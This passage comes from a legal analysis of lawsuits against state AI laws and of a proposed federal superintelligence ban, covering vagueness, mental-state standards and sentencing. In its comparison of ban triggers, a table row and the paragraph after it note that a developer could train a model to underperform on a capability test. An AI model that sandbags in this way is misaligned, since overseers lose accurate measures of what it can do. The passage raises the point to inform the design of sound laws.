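xAI appealed on the day it lost. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts usually consider a party's chances before they grant an order like this, so the judges probably thought xAI had a serious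 argument. But nobody can tell whether that argument concerned free speech or only Frank's reasoning about delay.

The appeal was still pending in November, when the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff discussed it in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026). He thinks it may soon clarify some of the limits on AI regulation, including what state of mind a company must have before a state can punish it. But the court is reviewing the refusal of a preliminary injunction, and it could easily reverse or affirm on irreparable harm alone, as it did in *Maixner*, without clarifying those limits.

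### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. The summary must include, among other things, where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes valuable trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal, who sits on the federal trial court in Riverside, California, refused a preliminary injunction on 5 March 2026. Unlike Frank, he looked at the merits, and he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint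 that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

The free-speech claim depends on how courts treat commercial speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, but they give the government more latitude when it requires a business to describe its own product. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertisements, the government may require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to its aim and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to business disclosure rules that do not qualify for that lenient test. California has told the appeals court that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

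In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, another of Musk's companies, in a similar challenge to a California law that made social networks report how they define and moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar material. The court applied strict scrutiny because those reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested subjects. AB 2013 looks easier to defend because a dataset's source and size are facts.

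The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. The words "high-level summary" leave a developer unsure how much detail to give. But AB 2013 carries no prison term, so a ruling that it is clear enough would be of little help in deciding whether a statute with a 20-year sentence is clear enough.

On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The result will matter to the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, which would also make developers hand over information about their models. But developers would give that information to the government, whereas AB 2013 makes them publish it, which strengthens their trade-secret objection because competitors can read it.

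### Colorado's AI Act

xAI's third suit made the argument that matters most for a ban on building models. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It claimed that the law burdens interstate commerce and that developing a model is an expressive act, so a state that dictates how to do it is regulating speech.

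A free-speech claim is stronger against Colorado's law than it would be against a limit on computing power, because the law's definition of discrimination exempts systems that try to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. A developer could argue that the state has taken a side in a political debate and written it into the rules for training. But rejecting a loan applicant is an action, and laws against discrimination in lending have long applied to human bankers without raising much of a free-speech problem.

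No judge has had to choose between these views. The U.S. Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, then joined xAI and Colorado's attorney general in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might replace the law. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered that Colorado would not enforce the law until after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction, and barred penalties for anything that happened up to 14 days after that ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state had also asked for the pause, though some news coverage treated it as a defeat for the state. The law did not take effect on 30 June as planned, and AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, now lists it with a date of 1 January 2027.

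In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In Minnesota, it filed a statement that took no side on the injunction but warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The department normally defends federal statutes, though, so its role would be very different in a case about the Sanders–Casar bill. A developer in that case also could not argue that an act of Congress conflicts with federal law or intrudes on interstate commerce.

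### Election deepfakes

Challengers have done best against laws that punish people for publishing something. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted an AI-generated parody in which Vice President Harris appeared to say things she never said. In September, California's governor signed AB 2839, which banned deceptive election content and required labels on parody, and Kohls sued the same day. About two weeks later Judge John Mendez suspended nearly all of the law because it restricted speech based on its content and did not use the least restrictive means. In August 2025 he struck it down. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block such content, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects websites from liability for their users' posts.

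In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed flyers with photos of candidates altered to add things like pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge held on 16 September that Montana's deepfake law restricts speech by content and viewpoint and fails strict scrutiny. Protecting elections is a compelling interest, but the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

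These rulings follow from *Brown* and the other cases on content-based laws, because a flyer or a video about a candidate is political speech, whatever software produced it. They would help someone challenging a law like Tennessee's original bill, which regulated what a chatbot may talk about, but would be of almost no help to a company training a model to find security holes.

### Who can sue before enforcement, and when

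Kohls also challenged a Minnesota deepfake law and lost. That law covers only fakes realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe them. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, so the law does not apply to them. Kohls also argued that the law would scare others out of sharing his work, but his evidence did not support this, since people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion.

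His fellow plaintiff, state legislator Mary Franson, had shared the same video without a label. The law arguably forbade that, so she could sue. But she had waited 16 months to do so, and the court upheld the refusal of an injunction for that reason alone. She argued that the delay should be counted from 2024, when the legislature amended the law. The judges disagreed because the amendment changed only the timing and the penalties, and she had voted for the original law. Her lawyer said the plaintiffs wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but the court replied that it "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide.

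| Challenger and law | Law enacted | Suit filed | Result of the request for an injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls, California election deepfakes (AB 2839) | September 2024 | Same day | Granted in October 2024; law struck down in August 2025 |
| Kohls and Franson, Minnesota election deepfakes | May 2023 | September 2024 | Refused; Kohls could not sue and Franson waited too long |
| xAI, California training data (AB 2013) | September 2024 | December 2025 | Refused in March 2026 because xAI was unlikely to win; on appeal |
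| xAI, Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | May 2024 | April 2026 | No ruling; enforcement paused by agreement |
| Accountability in State Government, Montana deepfakes (SB 25) | 2025 | May 2026 | Granted in September 2026, for the plaintiffs only |
| xAI, Minnesota nudification (HF 1606) | May 2026 | July 2026 | Refused in September 2026; law suspended during the appeal |

Delay hurts some challengers more than others. xAI waited about 15 months to sue California, much longer than it waited in Minnesota, and Bernal still considered its arguments. The Montana plaintiffs sued the year after their law passed, but only weeks after the candidates' complaints, when the threat had become concrete. A developer who objects to a ban on building models should still sue as soon as it becomes law, especially in the Eighth Circuit. The Sanders–Casar pause would begin immediately, so a company with a training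 run under way would have only days to ask for an emergency order.

That company could easily show a threat of enforcement, since it can count its operations and see that the pause covers the run. Capability bans would be harder to challenge before a prosecution, because a company would have to say that its model arguably can deceive people or help design weapons, and prosecutors could later quote the lawsuit. A company that tells the court its models are perfectly safe might, like Kohls, have no right to sue because the law does not apply to it.

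Investors, customers and others who fear a ban's indirect effects would need better evidence than Kohls had, such as a funder who withdrew because of the law. Officials may also try to end a suit by promising not to enforce the law. In Montana, the commissioner said he would dismiss the candidates' complaints, but the judge let the case continue.

An injunction against an AI law may protect only the plaintiffs who won it. The Montana injunction covers the committee and Bartel, so the state can still enforce its law against everybody else. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. One AI lab could therefore win an order blocking enforcement of a federal ban against it while its competitors remained subject to the ban, which would give each of them strong reasons to sue.

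### Why these cases leave a training ban undecided

HF 1606 does not stop anyone from building an image generator. xAI told the court that it can switch off the editing feature selectively, and a company that trains such a model and uses it only in-house has no outside users who could nudify images of people. If the Eighth Circuit finds the law overbroad because it ignores consent, Minnesota could add a consent requirement, and whether a state may penalize training a model would remain undecided.

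If the court adopts the state's theory about tools and holds that an image generator is a product, even though people make pictures with it, that holding would apply even more easily to a model that writes malicious software. The opposite ruling would help developers less, because a court might protect image generators on the ground that drawing is expressive, without addressing hacking.

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about the data used to train their models. A law that forbids the training raises a question about liberty to act, which precedent on factual disclosures cannot settle. The deepfake rulings are even less relevant to such a law, because the plaintiffs had made and distributed their own political messages.

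Colorado's is the only pending suit that raises the question of whether developing a model is itself expression. If the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 in roughly its present form, xAI can renew its request for an injunction. The judge might avoid the question by ruling on interstate commerce grounds, or by holding that a lending system is conduct even if a chatbot is speech.

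## Is a ban on superintelligence too vague to enforce?

A vagueness challenge does not depend on training being speech, so it may be the best argument left to a company that keeps its models private. xAI failed to win an injunction with this argument against a California disclosure law, but that law carries no prison term.

### When a law is too vague

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court gave two main reasons for striking down vague laws. They deny people fair notice, because nobody can avoid a crime without knowing what it is. They also invite arbitrary enforcement, because police, judges and juries end up deciding case by case what the law means. The Court still upheld the ordinance in that case, which banned noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. Richard Grayned had been arrested under it at a 1969 demonstration outside a high school in Rockford,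 Illinois. "Tends to disturb" is imprecise, but a judge can ask how a particular noise was affecting the normal work of a particular school.

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague a California law that required people who wandered the streets to give police "credible and reliable" identification on request. San Diego police had stopped Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years while he was out walking. The law let each officer decide what was credible, and the Court called this lack of enforcement standards a more important defect than the lack of notice.

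How precise a law must be depends on what it regulates and what penalties it carries. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. The Court said business regulation can be less precise because companies can study the rules and ask officials what they mean. The opinion is also a main source of the rule that laws need more precision if they carry criminal penalties, and most of all if they threaten free speech. A requirement that the accused acted knowingly can make up for some unclear wording. An AI ban would apply mainly to companies with large legal departments, which helps the government, but the prison terms would push a court to require clearer wording.

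### What the Supreme Court struck down and what it kept

The best precedent for a developer challenging the ban is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The case concerned a federal statute that imposed at least 15 years in prison on gun offenders with three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. The statute counted as violent any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to ignore what the person had done, imagine the typical version of the crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough.

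One of Samuel Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The Court had already interpreted the clause in four cases without finding a workable standard, and this time it struck the clause down. Justice Scalia wrote that judges had no reliable way to choose the typical case and no measure of how much risk was enough. He added that the many laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did were still valid.

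In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause by five votes to four. The government had used it to try to deport James Dimaya, an immigrant from the Philippines with two burglary convictions. Deportation is a civil matter, but the Court applied the standard for criminal laws because the penalty is so severe.

The government would rely on two cases from 2010. In one, *Humanitarian Law Project*, the plaintiffs also argued that words such as "training" and "expert advice or assistance" were too vague. The Court held that the words were clear enough to cover the lessons the plaintiffs wanted to give. Congress had defined training as teaching a specific skill, and the Court contrasted the statute's terms with words like "annoying", which depend on personal judgment.

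In *Skilling v. United States*, the Court upheld a vague law by narrowing it. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, had been accused of depriving shareholders of his "honest services". Three justices thought the phrase too vague to enforce. The majority limited it to bribes and kickbacks, which lower courts had long treated as its core, and Skilling had taken neither. A judge would find it harder to narrow a ban on superintelligence in this way, because there are no earlier prosecutions to show what conduct is at its core.

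### The bill, phrase by phrase

The September summary from Sanders and Casar used "match or exceed", while the introduced bill's main test is whether a system outperforms people in most domains or tasks. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office used a third phrase, "surpass human intelligence". *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), Aspen Digital's handbook comparing legal definitions of AI, warns that changing a few words can substantially change a law's reach. A court would look at the text Congress enacted, but the sponsors could return to their earlier wording if they reintroduce the bill in January, so both versions are worth testing for vagueness.

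OpenAI's Astra is a useful test case. The company released it on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, and newer versions were on sale in December 2026.

#### "Match or exceed" human capabilities "across a broad range"

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A company whose president says this would have trouble claiming it didn't know that "match or exceed" might cover its model. Astra was probably illegal under the summary's definition from the day it went on sale.

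OpenAI still could not have been certain, because the summary did not specify which humans a model should be compared with. Hammond writes in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that frontier models now make mathematical discoveries in an afternoon that are worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Ganglani (2026), a software writer, writes in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the best models still fail tasks a competent intern can handle. Both can be true of the same model, so the answer depends on whether it is compared with a mathematician, an intern or an average adult.

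The introduced text is more favorable to Astra. Ganglani concludes from it that no AI on the market is superintelligent, which seems right for now. But applying the test to a better model would require counting the tasks on which it beats people, and there is no agreed list of tasks. A model that outdid experts at nearly everything would clearly be covered, and a court would probably let that prosecution go ahead. But a developer whose model beat people at around half of intellectual work could not know whether the ban covered it.

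The bill's alternative definition, a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, is even vaguer. Ganglani notes that it could cover a narrow model that is good only at designing pathogens. Nobody can safely test whether a model meets this definition by letting it try, so a jury would have to imagine the attempt, including how much money and laboratory access the model would have. This is close to the exercise the Court rejected in *Johnson*.

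#### "Can easily be modified"

This phrase comes from the September summary and resembles established language in federal gun law, which treats as a firearm any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court let the government apply that law to some kits of unfinished gun parts, noting that a person could turn one of them into a working pistol in about 21 minutes. The Court was interpreting the statute, not deciding whether it was vague, but the justices treated "readily" as a word that courts can apply.

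Everybody knows what a gun kit will become when it is finished, but a developer does not know what a model will be able to do after more training or with better tools. How easily a model can be modified also depends on who is modifying it. OpenAI could modify Astra far more easily than its customers could, because they do not have the weights, while anybody can retrain a model whose weights are public. OpenAI could not have known whether Astra counted as easy to modify unless the law specified a budget, a time limit and a level of skill.

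#### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

If the bill's six traits are only examples of what "could lead to" superintelligence, the offence has almost no limits. Better memory or better reading comprehension could lead to superintelligence. No developer could know whether Astra was legal. A court would have even less evidence to rely on than in *Johnson*, because burglaries are common and nobody has yet seen a trait lead to superintelligence.

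A judge would more likely treat the six traits as a complete list. *Skilling* supports that kind of narrowing, and courts generally resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The phrase "could lead to" would then only explain why Congress chose these traits. Congress could remove the risk by deleting it.

#### "Automate or greatly accelerate" AI research

The first trait on the list is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, AI systems were doing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites that figure and a September report from OpenAI that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

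It is hard to say whether 26 percent amounts to automating "the process." The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between automating tasks, automating a whole process, and speeding up progress. He expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. On his account, a model that completes thousands of research tasks has not automated research. A prosecutor would answer that a factory can automate production and still employ some workers.

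The bill does not give a baseline for "greatly accelerate." A model may speed up research compared with engineers working alone, or compared with last year's model. Software has helped tune AI models for years, which Ganglani calls a weak form of self-improvement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which would probably count as great acceleration, but it made that estimate after the models existed.

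OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly claim they had no warning about this trait, given what they have published. A small company whose coding assistant saves AI engineers an hour a day would have a much stronger vagueness defence. Narayanan suggests a clearer target, the closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. A company knows whether it has removed its staff from the process, although a statute would still have to define how much human involvement is enough.

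### If the ban covers models already on sale

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw existing models, based on the sponsors' own account of what those models can do, which includes hacking into computers and automating research. Reason acknowledges that people could argue about whether an acceleration is great, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

This is a serious objection to the policy, but taken literally it weakens the vagueness claim, because a law that plainly bans every leading model gives their developers clear notice. Ganglani's view that no current AI qualifies does not contradict Reason's, because he is discussing the definition of superintelligence. He calls the precursor category much "squishier".

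Enforcement is more likely to be the problem. If the law as written prohibits Astra, Claude and their competitors, but Congress did not mean to shut down the whole industry, prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge. An administration could pick the company it liked least. The Court objected to similar discretion in *Kolender*, and fair notice does not cure it.

Supporters of the bill reply that the law often leaves borderline cases to experts. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, attributes this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

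Drug law provides good support for the view that such a ban could survive a vagueness challenge. Since 1986, federal law has punished people who sell a substance "substantially similar" to a banned drug for human consumption, and chemists often testify on opposite sides about whether two molecules are similar enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), decided eight days before *Johnson*, the Supreme Court left that law standing. The Court required prosecutors to prove that the seller knew the drug was controlled or knew the features that made it similar, and said this requirement eased concerns about vagueness.

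The comparison is limited because the chemists compare one molecule with another that Congress or an agency has already named, whereas AI experts would compare a model with human ability in general. AI experts also disagree on vocabulary. Hammond uses "Super Intelligence" for persistent agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions", which many people would say exist already. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the same term as the heading for its general AI work on its page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 2026). A statutory definition would override these uses, but a jury would still hear experts disagree about how to measure what it describes. Expert testimony also comes at trial, but the developer needs to know before the training run whether the model would be prohibited.

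### Four ways to draw the line

*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Wayne Law Review article, observes that many governments are trying to regulate AI but few can say what it is. It also considers alternatives to regulating AI systems as such. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by tying the crime to something easier to check than superintelligence.

| Trigger for the crime | Can a developer know before training? | Easiest way around it | How it becomes outdated |
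|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Split or disguise the computation | Better methods need less of it |
| Benchmark scores | No, only after testing | Make the model underperform | Models outgrow the test |
| Named list | Yes, but only for models already listed | Release a slightly different model | New models appear constantly |
| Agency ruling | Yes, once the agency answers | Leave facts out of the application | Slowly, if the agency keeps up |

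A computing threshold gives developers the best notice because they can calculate a training run's total in advance. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second together perform 10^19 a second. They would reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, and 10^26 in about 116 days. The statute would have to specify whether to count failed runs, later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate training data. Otherwise a company could stay under the threshold by dividing one large run into several smaller ones, or by training a small model with little computation on the answers of a large one.

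The threshold also becomes outdated. As methods improve, developers can build dangerous models that fall below it, and as models grow, harmless ones cross it. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, S. 2938, would partly address this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition by rule, subject to Congress's approval, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

A benchmark measures ability more directly. The law could ban any model that scores above a fixed mark on, say, a test of replicating AI research. The mark would be clear, but the score depends on the tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and how skilfully the tester prompts it. A company could also train its model to do badly on the test, or avoid testing it. The law would have to fix the procedure and let an outside body run it. Even then, a developer would learn the result only after building the model,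 so a fair version would punish keeping or using a model after it scores above the mark, rather than training it.

A list of banned models, like a drug schedule, leaves no doubt about what is on it. But chemists got around the drug schedules by slightly changing a listed molecule and selling the new, unlisted drug, which is why Congress passed the "substantially similar" rule in 1986. An AI developer could likewise retrain a listed model slightly and rename it. A list also cannot include a model that does not exist yet, so it is better suited to a ban on possessing or sharing weights than to a ban on training.

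The last method is to have an agency rule in writing on a developer's plan before work begins. It is then a crime to go ahead without permission or against the ruling, so the offence is clear even if the definition of superintelligence is vague. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court counted the chance to ask officials in advance in a law's favour. It has also let an agency's decision complete the definition of a crime, as in 1991, when it unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power to ban new drugs temporarily.

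The agency has to issue its ruling before the conduct it penalizes. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside decisions against the Fox and ABC television networks because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its indecency policy after the broadcasts. Congress should also give the agency explicit power to define the banned traits. Since 2024 judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they still respect a statute that authorizes the agency to define a term. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* discusses the 2024 change.

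A workable law could combine two of the four methods by requiring developers who use enough computing power to apply to the agency, which would decide what they may build. Small developers working on clever methods would escape this requirement unless the agency could also order a particular company to apply. The testing programme in S. 2938 could provide part of this system.

The Sanders–Casar bill comes close to this by requiring a charter for advanced AI. But its ban on the listed traits seems to apply whether or not the department has ruled, so a company could hold a charter and still be prosecuted over a trait the department had examined. Congress could prevent that by making the department's written approval a complete defence for any ability the developer had disclosed.

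## What must a prosecutor prove, and how heavy can the punishment be?

Even a clear ban can catch people who break it by accident. Suppose a company trains a model to write better software, then tests it and finds that it can also break into well-defended networks. Whether anyone has committed a crime depends on what the prosecutor must prove about the staff's state of mind. Judges have developed fairly firm rules on that question, but they have been much less willing to limit the sentences legislatures can set.

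### Knowing the facts

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that to convict Harold Staples of possessing an unregistered machine gun, prosecutors had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically. The rifle had altered parts that made this possible, but Staples said it had never fired automatically for him. The offense carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute did not specify what the owner had to know. The Court reasoned that many Americans lawfully own rifles, so owning one does not by itself alert a person to a possible crime. It also doubted that Congress meant to impose such a harsh penalty on people who did not know the facts.

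The justices presume that Congress wants this kind of proof for serious crimes generally. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), a company's owner had sold films of an actress made before she turned 18. Read literally, the statute's word "knowingly" covered shipping the films but not her age. The Court applied it to both, partly because a courier who delivered an unopened box of such films would otherwise be guilty of a felony.

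*Ruan v. United States* (2022) involved rules closer to a licensing system for AI. Doctors may prescribe opioids, but only for proper medical reasons, and two doctors were serving sentences of more than 20 years after being convicted of prescribing outside that limit. The Court held that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorised. An AI company with a charter would be in a similar position if it honestly believed the charter covered a training run.

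Courts relax the rule for goods that are obviously dangerous. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), prosecutors did not have to prove that the owners of hand grenades knew the grenades were unregistered, since nobody should be surprised that the government regulates them. In *United States v. International Minerals* (1971), a company that shipped corrosive acid could not plead ignorance of the labelling rules, but the Court added that a person who honestly thought he was shipping distilled water would be innocent.

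A company that trained a model past 10^25 operations during the Sanders–Casar pause would resemble the acid shipper, because it can count its operations and ought to know that they are regulated. The company whose model unexpectedly turned out to be able to hack is more like the man who believed he was shipping distilled water.

Congress can override the presumption by writing another standard into the statute. The Supreme Court has never decided whether due process forbids strict liability for every serious crime. Appeals courts disagreed in the 1980s over a law against selling protected birds. The Sixth Circuit threw out a charge against a man who had sold a necklace of hawk and owl talons, because he faced up to two years in prison without any proof that he knew he was doing wrong. The Third Circuit upheld the same law in another case. Congress resolved the disagreement in 1986 by adding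 "knowingly" to the law. A strict liability crime with a 20-year sentence would be much harder to defend than the original bird law.

### An ability that appears after training

The table applies each standard to the company with the hacking model. In one version nobody foresaw the model's hacking ability, and in the other a safety engineer had warned managers that there was a one-in-four chance of it.

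| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | Nobody expected the ability | The engineer had warned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company wanted the banned ability | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knowledge | The company was practically certain the model would have it | Not guilty | Not guilty of training it |
| Recklessness | The company knew of a substantial, unjustified risk and went ahead | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
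| Negligence | A careful developer would have noticed the risk | Depends on what other labs foresaw | Probably guilty |
| Strict liability | The model has the ability | Guilty | Guilty |

Existing laws and bills use most of these standards. According to the text from the U.S. Congress, Senator Hawley's bill against AI trade with China would punish only people who act "willfully", which usually means knowing that the act is unlawful. A user who had never heard of the ban would not be acting willfully, although CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, warned that the bill could in effect jail people for downloading DeepSeek's app. Minnesota's election deepfake law, as enacted in 2023, covered anyone who "knows or reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy. "Reasonably should know" is a negligence standard.

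The Sanders–Casar bill's recklessness standard would, awkwardly, make a lab safer in court if it never asked its staff to predict dangerous abilities, because the engineer's warning is the best evidence against the company. Prosecutors can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they must show that the accused believed a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. Believing there was a one-in-four chance would not be enough.

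A negligence standard would stop labs from benefiting when they fail to investigate a model's dangers, since a jury would judge a careless lab by what its competitors foresaw. But it would also allow long prison terms for people who never realised there was a danger. It would probably be better to keep recklessness as the standard for the serious crime and create a separate, lesser offence of training a large model without first assessing its likely abilities.

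Recklessness also requires an unjustified risk, and developers would dispute that their risks were unjustified. A jury might have to weigh a small chance that a model would be dangerous against the model's expected medical or commercial benefits. Leading labs publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they expect future models to reach, so a prosecutor could portray almost any frontier training run as a conscious risk. Developers would reply that they had planned safeguards for those abilities.

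The summary from Sanders and Casar extends the penalties to attempts. An attempt ordinarily requires intent to commit the crime, so someone whose reckless training run produced a harmless model would probably not be guilty of an attempt.

The company learns what it has built when it reads the test results. Engineers who then keep the weights while they discuss what to do may be guilty of possession even if the training was innocent, unless Congress adds an exemption like the one in the chemical weapons law.

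### When executives answer for the company

A company can be guilty because of what its employees did at work, but its officers normally are not guilty just because the company is. Food and drug law is an exception. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and weak medicines, without proof that he knew about them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Under these cases, an officer with the authority to prevent or correct the violation is responsible unless he was powerless to do so.

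Ganglani reads the superintelligence bill's prison terms as applying to the individuals responsible, meaning executives and potentially the researchers who build the systems. If "responsible" had the same meaning as in food law, a chief executive could go to prison over a model's ability that she had never been told about.

A court would probably resist that reading because the penalties in the food and drug cases were so much lighter. Park paid $250 in fines. The longest jail terms that courts have commonly discussed are the three months given to Austin and Peter DeCoster, egg producers whose farms caused a salmonella outbreak. The Eighth Circuit upheld those terms 2–1 in 2016. If the bill requires recklessness, as Reason reports, the prosecutor would have to show that each executive personally knew of the risk. An executive who approved the run after reading the engineer's warning would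 risk conviction, while a colleague who never saw it might not.

### A higher minimum where the law punishes speech

The presumption about knowledge guides how courts read statutes, but the First Amendment sets a minimum mental-state requirement that a legislature cannot remove. That requirement comes from *Smith v. California* (1959), the Los Angeles bookseller's case, in which the Court rejected strict liability for booksellers even though obscene books had no First Amendment protection.

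*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) clarified the minimum mental state the government must prove to punish threats. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages, some of which frightened her so much that she cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him based on how a reasonable person would understand the messages. The Supreme Court required proof of recklessness, meaning that he was aware that others could regard his messages as threatening and sent them anyway.

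The recklessness standard in the Sanders–Casar bill would probably satisfy the First Amendment for most of the banned traits, even if a court regarded training as partly expressive. It is less certain that recklessness would be enough for the ban on weapons "uplift." In *Counterman*, the Court noted that it requires proof of intent to punish incitement because incitement is so close to ordinary political advocacy. A developer would argue that a model that explains nerve agents deserves the same protection. The government would cite Arthur's conviction for giving a private lesson in explosives.

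Minnesota's nudification law is the first serious test of strict liability for an AI company. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes Judge Frank as describing it as "a civil statute". The presumption against strict liability for serious crimes therefore does not directly apply, but the First Amendment can still require fault in civil cases. Since 1974, for example, the Supreme Court has not allowed states to impose strict liability for defamation.

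Jeff Kosseff objected to the law in a July 2026 radio interview, MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), because a provider can be liable even if it tries to prevent nudified images. xAI says there is no business case for offering the tool in Minnesota on those terms, and if it withdraws the tool, people lose the lawful uses too. Kosseff regards the law's aim as worthy and thinks Minnesota has a better case than California had with its election deepfake law, because intimate images are easier to regulate than political speech.

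His argument is strong if image generation is speech, which Minnesota disputes. Manufacturers of ordinary products often face strict liability for defects. But a car maker can usually fix a defect without removing lawful uses, whereas image-editing software may be unable to determine whether the woman in a photograph agreed to the edit. A rule that protected companies that took reasonable precautions, or that imposed liability only after a complaint, would achieve much of the same effect with less risk of being struck down.

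### How long a prison term can be

The Eighth Amendment, which binds the states as well as Congress, limits sentences by forbidding cruel and unusual punishments. These limits rarely help adults who receive prison terms.

In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for a man with no earlier felony convictions who possessed 672 grams of cocaine. Under Justice Kennedy's controlling opinion, only sentences "grossly disproportionate" to the crime are unconstitutional. In *Ewing v. California* (2003), the Court upheld a term of 25 years to life for stealing three golf clubs, because the thief had a long record and the state wanted to keep repeat offenders in prison. Both votes were five to four. In 1983, the Court struck down a life sentence for a man who wrote a bad cheque for $100, but such challenges very rarely succeed.

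A 20-year maximum for recklessly building a dangerous model would almost certainly survive an Eighth Amendment challenge. The developer would stress that nobody had been hurt, but the government would cite Harmelin, in which the defendant had only possessed cocaine. Judges would also consider the sentence the developer actually received, which might be far below 20 years. If the final statute allowed 20 years only when an extra fact was present, such as actual harm, a jury would have to find that fact beyond a reasonable doubt.

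Tennessee's original bill would be easier to challenge as disproportionate. Its 15-year minimum would apply to a first offender who had trained a chatbot to be a companion, and a state would struggle to argue that this conduct is comparable to the drug trade. Even so, *Harmelin* and *Ewing* suggest that the developer should rely mainly on free speech.

### How large a fine can be

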